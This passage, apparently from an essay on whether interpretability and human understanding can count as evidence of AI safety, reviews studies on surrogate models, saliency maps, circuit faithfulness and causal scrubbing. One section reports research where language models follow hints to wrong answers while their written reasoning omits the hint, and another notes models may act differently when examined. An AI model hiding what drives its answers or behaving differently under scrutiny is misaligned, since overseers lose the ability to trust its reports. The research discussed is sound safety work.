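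The comments are in some ways better evidence than the scores. In one position a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where Black would be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the natural one. The bishop takes two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and in one continuation this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how the pawn had become a target. This player had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on the concept, but found two of four afterwards. Teaching didn't always work. On a concept that involved valuing space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and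 missed it in another afterwards.

In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that machines can guide discovery and teaching at the highest human level. The study makes it plausible that the world's best players can lack a concept and at least partly learn it from a few examples. But Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another version of AlphaZero, so the results give little indication of how much of the program's play depends on concepts that people would find much harder to learn, or could not learn at all.

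### Concepts that nobody could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such unlearnable concepts alien. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the hope that these concepts are rare or unimportant, has two versions. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Neither is precise yet, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the class and to say how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour.

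A single alien concept vital to a model's behaviour would refute the strong version, while refuting the weak version would require showing that alien concepts were responsible for most of the important behaviour. Both would be hard to show by experiment. A grandmaster who fails to learn a concept from four puzzles may learn it from forty, and the strong version allows people unlimited time, good explanations and whatever memory aids they need. A mathematical proof might settle the matter, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for one.

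Even a proof of the strong version would be little help to an assessor who has to decide next month whether to approve a model. The assessor needs people who understand the model now, and knowing that somebody could understand it after thirty years of study is not much use.

### Understanding a model through a simpler one

When a model uses unfamiliar concepts, people can study a simpler model that uses familiar ones. Developers can train this simpler model, called a surrogate, to give approximately the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends surrogates simple enough for laypeople to follow, such as short lists of rules or small decision trees. He restricts the claim to models whose inputs mean something to people, such as a patient's age.

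His main example is a model that classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is too complicated to read. Researchers extracted a single tree from it as a surrogate, and people in a user study could use this tree to identify high-risk groups and work out what would change a patient's classification. Páez argues that users who can do such things understand the original model, even though the surrogate doesn't describe it accurately. Like Elgin, he thinks that understanding can rest on falsehoods. But he requires that the surrogate approximate the original's performance reasonably well and that user studies confirm that people can work with it. Developers often skip the user studies. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular kind of explanation included one.

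A model usually has many equally accurate surrogates, and they may rely on different inputs. Páez takes this as a reason to judge a surrogate by what it helps particular people to do. A developer wants to find faults, a doctor to make a good decision, a patient to know what to change, and an examiner to know whether the model uses information it shouldn't.

A surrogate tree helps some of these people more than others. If one accurate tree uses a patient's age and another doesn't, the examiner can't tell from either whether the original model uses it. A patient can learn from a tree that lower cholesterol together with less smoking would change the classification, but not whether these changes would prevent the disease. Páez accepts that surrogates provide only correlations, not causes.

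Surrogates are weakest as support for a worst-case claim. The extracted tree performed worse than the forest, so the two must disagree about some patients, and overall accuracy doesn't show which. A surrogate could agree with a chat model on 999 of every thousand requests and differ on the one for a nerve agent, so a user who understood the surrogate perfectly would still be wrong about how the model responds to that request.

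### Does subject-relativity rule understanding out as evidence?

All this suggests a short argument against relying on understanding at all:

1. Whether a system is safe does not vary with the observer.
2. Whether anyone understands the system does vary with the observer.
3. Therefore, understanding cannot be evidence that the system is safe.

The first premise holds for people who merely inspect the system, because their understanding doesn't change how dangerous it is. A model that gives out recipes for poison is equally dangerous whether or not the person inspecting it knows chemistry. The premise doesn't always hold for the people who operate the system. Speith and colleagues note that human oversight of a system is possible only if certain people understand it. An operator who understands a model well enough to notice it going wrong and stop it in time makes the deployment safer. Understanding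 is then one of the safeguards, so the assessor has to check who will be operating the system, including at night.

The second premise is also true, but it implies less than it may seem to. Although only some people can predict how a model will treat the Java question, whether a given engineer can is an ordinary fact. Anyone can check it by writing down the engineer's predictions and running the model, even if they couldn't have made the predictions themselves.

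Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if evidence for a fact that is the same for everyone must also be available to everyone. Medicine provides a counterexample. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on who looks at the X-ray, but a trained radiologist can see signs of one where most people see grey smudges. The radiologist's understanding of the image is therefore subject-relative. We still treat the radiologist's judgement as evidence, and we know how much weight to give it once somebody has measured how often such judgements are wrong.

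The same reasoning applies to a team that examines models and passes those it believes to be safe. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that a model is safe as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe).

Suppose the team passes 95% of safe models and 19% of unsafe ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by five. If the team passes 95% of unsafe models as well, a pass is worth nothing, however deeply the team feels it understands them. (That feeling has measurable errors of its own.)

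The reply succeeds, but it requires an independent check on whether the team was right, which developers rarely have. Radiologists can get one from biopsies and from what later happens to the patient. But no event can confirm a team's claim that a model will never help with a dangerous request, although a failure can disprove it.

The team also needs a long record. Even a team that has never passed an unsafe model must have examined about 300 unsafe models before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Those models must also resemble the next one it examines. A radiologist's record with adult chests is a poor guide to how well they read scans of infants, and a new model may differ from its predecessors in ways nobody has noticed. Unlike a tumour, a model may also behave differently when it is being examined. Speith and colleagues add that a company explaining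 its own system may have an interest in giving outsiders false confidence, so the record should come from cases in which the team had the same incentives to call a model safe.

Once a team has such a record, its understanding no longer matters for cases like those in the record. An oracle that gave no reasons but was right equally often would be just as good evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar contrast between believing a prediction because of the predictor's track record and believing it because of the content of an explanation. The record may not apply to a new kind of model, but the team can at least say what it thinks the model is doing and why, and other people can test that explanation without first trusting the team.

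## How far the feeling of understanding can be trusted

A team that says it understands a model may be describing the feeling that an explanation of the model makes sense. How much weight an assessor should give that feeling depends on how often false explanations also make sense to people.

### Trout's case against the feeling

False explanations very often produce a feeling of understanding, according to *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002). The ancient physician Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile, and he presumably found this as satisfying as Darwin found natural selection. Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies true explanations, but objects that people treat it as a sign of truth, although much of it comes from two biases that have little to do with truth.

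Hindsight is one reason the feeling of understanding can mislead. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, two psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% showed a hindsight bias, generally remembering the estimates as more accurate than they had been. An engineer explaining a model's refusal is in a similar position, because they already know that the model refused.

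People are also overconfident. In another experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time. Experts are overconfident too, including physicists and economists reasoning about their own subjects.

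Trout thinks the feeling does harm because people stop looking once they have it. After a plane crash, investigators may find that the crew was tired, the weather was bad and a radio message was misunderstood. These findings would hardly help anyone predict the next crash, even if they seem to explain this one completely, because tired crews often fly through bad weather and land safely. The story about the word "kill" has the same weakness until somebody tests it on a new question.

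Henk de Regt answered Trout's challenge in *Discussion Note: Making Sense of Understanding* (2004) by arguing that understanding does bear on knowledge. But he did not defend the feeling of understanding. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) quotes his view that the "phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function". He emphasises skill in using a theory instead. Trout also says that understanding must consist in something other than the feeling, so the two are closer than their exchange suggests, and they agree on the main point for an assessor.

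Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm disagree with both of them and think the "aha" experience has some value as evidence. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, calls it a fallible indicator and suggests that it may serve to signal when people know enough to get on with things, since complete understanding of anything would take too long. This is plausible for everyday life, but a signal good enough for deciding when to stop reading about bicycles may come much too early for somebody deciding whether to release a model.

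Ylikoski also criticises Trout's evidence. None of the experiments Trout cited tested how people judge explanations, and other psychologists have since questioned whether people are overconfident in general. To learn about the feeling of understanding an explanation, researchers should test it directly.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. People then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that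 required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

According to Ylikoski, participants' ratings of their original knowledge dropped strongly each time they re-rated it, and many were shocked by how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. They are usually right when they say they know the capital of France or the plot of a film, but they may think they know how a zipper works when they have only used one.

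Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding, and most of them apply to neural networks. People looking at an object can see how its parts fit together and believe they would know this without looking. A circuit diagram could easily have the same effect. People also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. "This feature detects violent wording" sounds like a mechanism but doesn't explain how the network detects that wording. Finally, people rarely have to give a full explanation, so they usually don't notice that they can't.

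*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that the question "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the music. People may therefore answer the easier question about use and take their answer as evidence that they understand the mechanism. A developer who can turn a model's refusals up or down could likewise mistake knowing how to control them for understanding how the model produces them.

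Ylikoski gives reasons to doubt that training protects scientists from overestimating their understanding. Journals give authors detailed instructions for reporting data and methods, but almost no guidance on explanations. Scientists also divide the work, so each has to judge whether colleagues in other specialities understand their part, and a scientist's own feeling of understanding can't show whether a colleague is competent. Keil's participants could at least compare their explanations with an expert's, but nobody has an expert explanation for a chat model.

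An assessor can still repeat most of the experiment. Each member of a team could rate their understanding of a refusal circuit, write out how it turns the Python question into a refusal, answer a question about a new case, and then rate their understanding again. This takes an afternoon, and a large drop in the ratings would be a good reason to ask more questions.

But the drop in ratings would not show which explanation was at fault. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered experiments that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. The exercise may therefore make people more modest about their understanding in general rather than reveal a particular gap. The answer about the new case is more informative than the change in ratings.

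In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal models, which force scientists to state exactly what they think, and preregistration, in which they commit to their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. Preregistration directly addresses the hindsight problem. If an engineer writes on Monday that the model will answer the Java question, they can't honestly say on Friday that they expected a refusal.

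### What explanations do to the people who read them

So far this concerns people who produced their own explanations, but officials who approve AI systems usually read explanations produced by another person or a program.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using two popular tools that show how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They observed 11 data scientists trying to find common problems, such as badly handled missing values, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Their job was to build models, so a lack of technical skill probably does not fully explain these results.

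In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it weighted them; the rest saw just its prediction. People who could see the two-fact model's weights were best at working out what it would predict.

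Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its outputs, but it did not help them decide when to follow the model. It also made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as the price it gave for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them. An assessor who wants to know whether people will catch a model's mistakes therefore has to test that separately from whether they can predict its outputs.

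Later studies of chat models found a similar problem with explanations in ordinary prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

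*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that people pay some attention to an explanation's content and that inconsistencies can make them more cautious, but a false explanation can also be consistent.

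Newer models have surpassed those used in both studies, but better prose is unlikely to solve the problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will get worse as AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Trout describes a trick in which someone tells a colleague that psychologists found people are more likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably say that this is obvious and explain why. The trickster then reveals that the psychologists found the opposite. The colleague could explain a false result, so the explanation was no evidence for it.

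Interpretability researchers can test a method by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the explanations look as convincing as those for a trained network, the method isn't detecting what a network learns in training.

Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing a clean outline of the object in the photograph even as the network lost everything it had learned. A simple edge-finding program without a neural network produced similar pictures. The outline of a bird can therefore come from edges in the photograph rather than from anything the network learned, though people who see it naturally think the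 network relied on the bird.

In their second test, they randomly reassigned the labels, so that a photograph of a bird might carry the label "teapot", and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. Some methods again gave pictures much like those for a properly trained network. But the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, responded to both kinds of randomisation.

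In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. They compared networks of several sizes from Pythia, a family of open language models, with randomised versions of those networks. Researchers commonly have a language model describe a feature after reading passages that activate it, then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict which other passages will activate the feature. In many settings, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

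A random network still receives real text, and it turns each occurrence of the word "kill" into similar numbers. An autoencoder could find a "kill" feature in those numbers, and the description "responds to the word 'kill'" would be correct. But the network has never learned to refuse anything, so the description could not explain a refusal. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are, since a trained network should represent more than individual words.

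*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of small regions, so some would seem active by chance, and the activity vanished once they corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has many similar false positives, because several kinds of method, including some causal ones, can give plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives.

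That seems right, although a random network is only one baseline, and a fairly easy one to beat. Passing the test shows that a method's results depend on training, but its account of what the network learned could still be wrong.

### One neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a mistake of this kind in a trained network, the language model BERT, which Google released in 2018. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a shared pattern. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several datasets, they often found a clear pattern within each one, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. The same happened with combinations of neurons.

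Suppose the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron are all about stopping processes in a programming forum, and all about snakes in a nature magazine. Two researchers who each saw only one of these sources would both feel quite sure they understood the neuron, but they would reach different conclusions. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this effect partly to the datasets, which each cover a narrow range of English, and partly to BERT's internal representation of sentences. Sentences from one dataset that strongly activate a neuron tend to lie close together in that representation, so they resemble each other in ways that may have little to do with the neuron.

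They suggest checking an interpretation on several datasets. This matters a great deal for safety claims, because the inputs that worry an assessor are often unlike the text on which researchers interpreted the model. Similarly, the refusal feature that Lee and colleagues describe worked on chat-formatted text but failed on web text. Researchers who have looked only at ordinary conversations have little reason to trust their labels on a prompt designed to defeat the refusal. Even when a label fits every dataset, a different explanation might fit them too.

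### A model's own account of itself

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Like any explanation, this working can leave out what caused the model to choose its answer, even though reading it can feel like watching the model think.

A model's explanation of its answer can sound convincing and still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

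Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often newer models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it left the hint out, which is a problem because people find longer explanations more convincing.

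They then trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone reading that reasoning would have found arguments for the wrong answers and no sign that the models had chosen them by following hints.

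Planted hints are rather artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The rate of this kind of rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

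The last two models did badly in the experiment with planted hints and well in this one, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. The two experiments also measure different things. Checking for contradictory answers reveals only rationalisations that lead to a contradiction, so a model that consistently follows a hidden bias would pass.

The evaluation organisation METR gave a more hopeful interpretation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a simple hint without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may not mention the hint. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them, the written reasoning almost always showed that the models had used them. This is a good reason to check a model's reasoning for signs of a complicated plan. It is much less reassuring about a simple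 bias, which a model may have even when its reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### What the feeling is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden flaw. A team studies each model, and with 80% of the sound models and 60% of the flawed ones, it comes away feeling that it understands why the model is safe.

The team then feels that it understands 720 sound models and 60 flawed ones. Since 60 of these 780 models are flawed, the team should lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 7.7% when it has the feeling.

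Now suppose the team instead uses a test that 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones pass. Then 855 sound models and 10 flawed ones pass, so a model that passes has a 10 in 865 chance of being flawed, or about 1.2%. The test does better mainly because flawed models usually fail it.

The feeling of understanding may be less informative than the 60% figure implies. If a method gives equally satisfying explanations of sound and flawed models, as some methods do for trained and random networks, a satisfying explanation leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%. The feeling is also nearly uninformative if the team keeps trying explanations until one feels right. With three independent attempts at the original rates, the team would find a satisfying explanation for 99.2% of sound models and 93.6% of flawed ones, so finding one would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 9.5%.

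A team's confusion about a model is more informative than its feeling of understanding. In the original example, the team lacks this feeling for 180 sound models and 40 flawed ones, so a model it can't make sense of has about an 18% chance of being flawed. Lipton and Grimm may be right that the feeling has some value, but on these numbers most of that value comes from noticing when the feeling is missing. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of a model the team could not explain, and how many explanations it tried before the one in the report.

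## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internals

Researchers often explain a refusal by pointing to something inside the network, such as a part that responds to violent wording. They can test the explanation by changing that part and checking whether the model still refuses. Neural networks suit Woodward's kind of intervention unusually well, because anyone who has the weights can overwrite a single activation, let the rest of the calculation run as normal, and repeat the experiment exactly. The results are much better evidence than a feeling of understanding, but they depend on choices the researchers make.

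### The steps of an experiment

Suppose a researcher thinks that a chat model refuses some harmless questions because one part of the network, *S*, detects violent wording.

1. State the hypothesis. It should say what *S* does and which other parts do not matter.
2. Choose the inputs. The researcher might collect refused questions such as "How do I kill a Java process?" and pair each with a version that has no violent word. (Asking about Java keeps the snake out of it.)
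3. Choose what replaces the altered activations.
4. Intervene. Run the model on a question, overwrite the activations of *S*, and let the later layers calculate from the new values.
5. Score the output, for example by how far the probability of a refusal falls.
6. Compare the score with a baseline. If overwriting randomly chosen parts of the same size also stops the refusals, the experiment reveals little about *S*.

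Call the score on an input *m(x)*, and call it *m(x; S ← h)* when the activations of *S* have been replaced by *h*. The effect of the intervention is then

*e(S, x) = m(x) − m(x; S ← h)*.

If the model refuses with probability 0.9 normally and 0.2 after the change, the effect is 0.7.

Most problems with ablation come from choosing what to replace the activations with. The simplest method sets them to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on an activation staying near its usual value. Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share. Resample ablation replaces the activations with those from another input.

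*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling rather than averaging, because an average may be a value that the network never produces. If a unit is always either +1 or −1, its average could be 0, and it is unclear how the later layers will respond to that.

Resampling from a carefully chosen input is called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "How do I stop a Java process?", stores the activations of *S*, and inserts them while the model processes the "kill" version. If the refusal disappears, *S* carried something the refusal depended on. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether *S* can make the model refuse the "stop" version. In path patching, the researcher changes only what *S* sends along one connection, which can show where the information goes.

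### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if the behaviour continues when only that part works normally. Barez and colleagues give each a score, averaged over the inputs being studied:

necessity of *S* = 1 − (average score with *S* replaced) / (average normal score)

sufficiency of *S* = (average score with everything except *S* replaced) / (average normal score).

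These two scores can be completely different. For example, a network could have two units, A and B, that both output 1 when a question contains violent wording, and the model could refuse if either unit outputs 1.

| Units removed | Refusal signal | Necessity score of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 0% |
| A and B | 0 | 100% |

Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce every refusal. A scores 100% on a sufficiency test, because A alone keeps the refusal signal at 1. But a researcher who stopped there would report that A is the refusal circuit and never find B. If a developer then removed A to stop needless refusals, the refusals would continue because B still produces them.

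Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. To catch it, researchers have to remove parts in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. A set of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

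The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that stop just before the indirect object. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary".

The study identified a circuit of 26 among the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

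A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable words. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 for the whole model, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They then replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They called this figure faithfulness, but it measures sufficiency, because it compares only outputs.

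Wang and colleagues also looked for redundancy and found plenty. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit and then tested whether it was complete. If a circuit *C* contains everything relevant, then removing any set of heads *K* from it should have the same effect as removing *K* from the whole model *M*:

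*F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)*,

where *F* is the average logit difference. This held for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched deliberately for sets that would break the match, they found one for which the two sides differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model on the sufficiency measure, closer than the 26-head circuit. But removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. An assessor who saw only the sufficiency scores would have preferred the less complete circuit.

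The explanation did make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the passage, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that some heads behaved in ways their account did not cover.

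### How much of the score comes from the method?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with variations of the method. The 87% depended heavily on details that readers of a summary would probably never see. Replacing connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores were lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when activations were replaced at every word position instead of only at those outside the positions that the circuit specifies. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

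The circuit's score even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first approach, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores.

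The scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case performance as well as the average. This is sensible, although the circuit could still perform much worse on a sentence outside the sample.

They do not conclude that one type of ablation is correct, because the two methods test different claims. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes has to work this out as well as choose between the names. Mean ablation leaves that information in place. A developer who reports a score without the ablation method has therefore left out part of the claim.

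Later studies found similar problems. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit derived from sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. That circuit kept only 5% of GPT-2's connections and scored low even on sentences about two people, so a larger circuit might transfer better.

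Researchers still use the indirect-object task, mainly as a convenient test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single word and the model gets some sentences wrong. Researchers now usually let an algorithm search for circuits. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the score by more than a set threshold. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs of the network and one backward calculation of gradients, but it can miss effects that depend on several connections at once.

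A newer tool, Circuit Tracer (2025), first replaces some of the network's layers with a more readable approximation built from features, then traces how the features influence one another. Its explanations can use recognisable concepts instead of numbered heads. But, as Barez and colleagues point out, the approximation may miss part of what the original network does, so a developer also has to check the explanation against the original.

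### Causal scrubbing

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe that ordinary ablation is good for finding which parts of a network matter, but not for finding what information each part carries. They designed causal scrubbing to test both. The researcher writes the hypothesis as *h = (G, I, c)*, where *G* is a diagram of the network's computation, *I* is a simpler diagram of what the network supposedly computes, and *c* links each step in *I* to a part of *G*.

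For refusals, *I* might have two checks, "Does the question contain a violent word?" and "Does it ask for instructions?", followed by a rule to refuse if both answers are yes. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick a question at random from the dataset, and start at the model's output.
2. Work backwards to each part that the hypothesis treats as important. Replace its activation with one from another question that gives the same answer to that part's check. For the violent-word part, the activation for the Java question could come from a question about killing time at an airport.
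3. Replace the activations of supposedly unimportant parts with those from any question at all.
4. Apply the same rules to the parts that feed into each important part, until nothing is left to replace.
5. Repeat this for many questions and average the results.

If the hypothesis is right, all this swapping should leave the behaviour roughly as it was:

*E*<sub>scrubbed</sub>*(h, D) ≈ E*<sub>x∈D</sub>*[f(x)]*,

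where *f* measures the behaviour and *D* is the dataset. Usually *f* is the model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. Researchers convert the result to a percentage by comparing it with a random baseline, such as the loss when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs. With a loss of 4.0 for the baseline, 2.0 for the model and 2.3 for the scrubbed model,

recovered = (4.0 − 2.3) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 1.7 / 2.0 = 85%.

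Now suppose that one input in a hundred is a dangerous request, and that the explanation fails completely on these, so the scrubbed model's loss on them is 4.0. For the overall loss to be 2.3, its loss on the other inputs must be about 2.28, so the explanation recovers about 86% of the loss there. Failing on every dangerous request therefore lowers the score by less than one percentage point. If only one input in a thousand were dangerous, it would lower the score by less than 0.1 percentage points. A recovered-loss score is an average over the dataset, so a developer can't use it to show that an explanation covers rare inputs.

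Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Two versions of their explanation, each covering part of the calculation, recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, but the full version recovered only 72%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps and so have more ways to fail, which makes it misleading to compare percentages for explanations that differ in detail.

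They also tested a popular account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The simple version recovered only 35%. A revised version, which let the model compare several words at a time and use some additional routes, recovered 86%. This is probably the best evidence that causal scrubbing is useful, since the test showed that a widely accepted explanation was too simple and helped to improve it.

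A false explanation can still get a good score. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which of them a part detects, and other tests have related difficulties. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts that suppress the behaviour, like the heads in GPT-2 that make the right name less likely.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote of its scores in a comment on the original post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He said he could not tell whether the explanations they had tested were nearly good enough or practically useless for safety. Redwood stopped working on interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform practical tasks, and he doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models larger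 than toy models. However, Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing as a popular way to verify circuits.

### "The whole model matters"

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, objects that causal scrubbing tests only whether an explanation is sufficient, not whether everything in it is necessary. Someone could propose that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. This hypothesis permits no meaningful swaps, so the scrubbed model recovers 100% of the original's performance. Yet the hypothesis explains no more than a complete record of the network's calculation would.

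A reply to Hubinger described experiments at Redwood with two remedies. One was to penalize an explanation for its size, measured by how many dimensions of the network's main stream of activations the model uses under that explanation. The other was to have an adversary try to add parts that had been left out of the explanation as unimportant. The explanation fails if the adversary can change the scrubbed model's predictions much this way.

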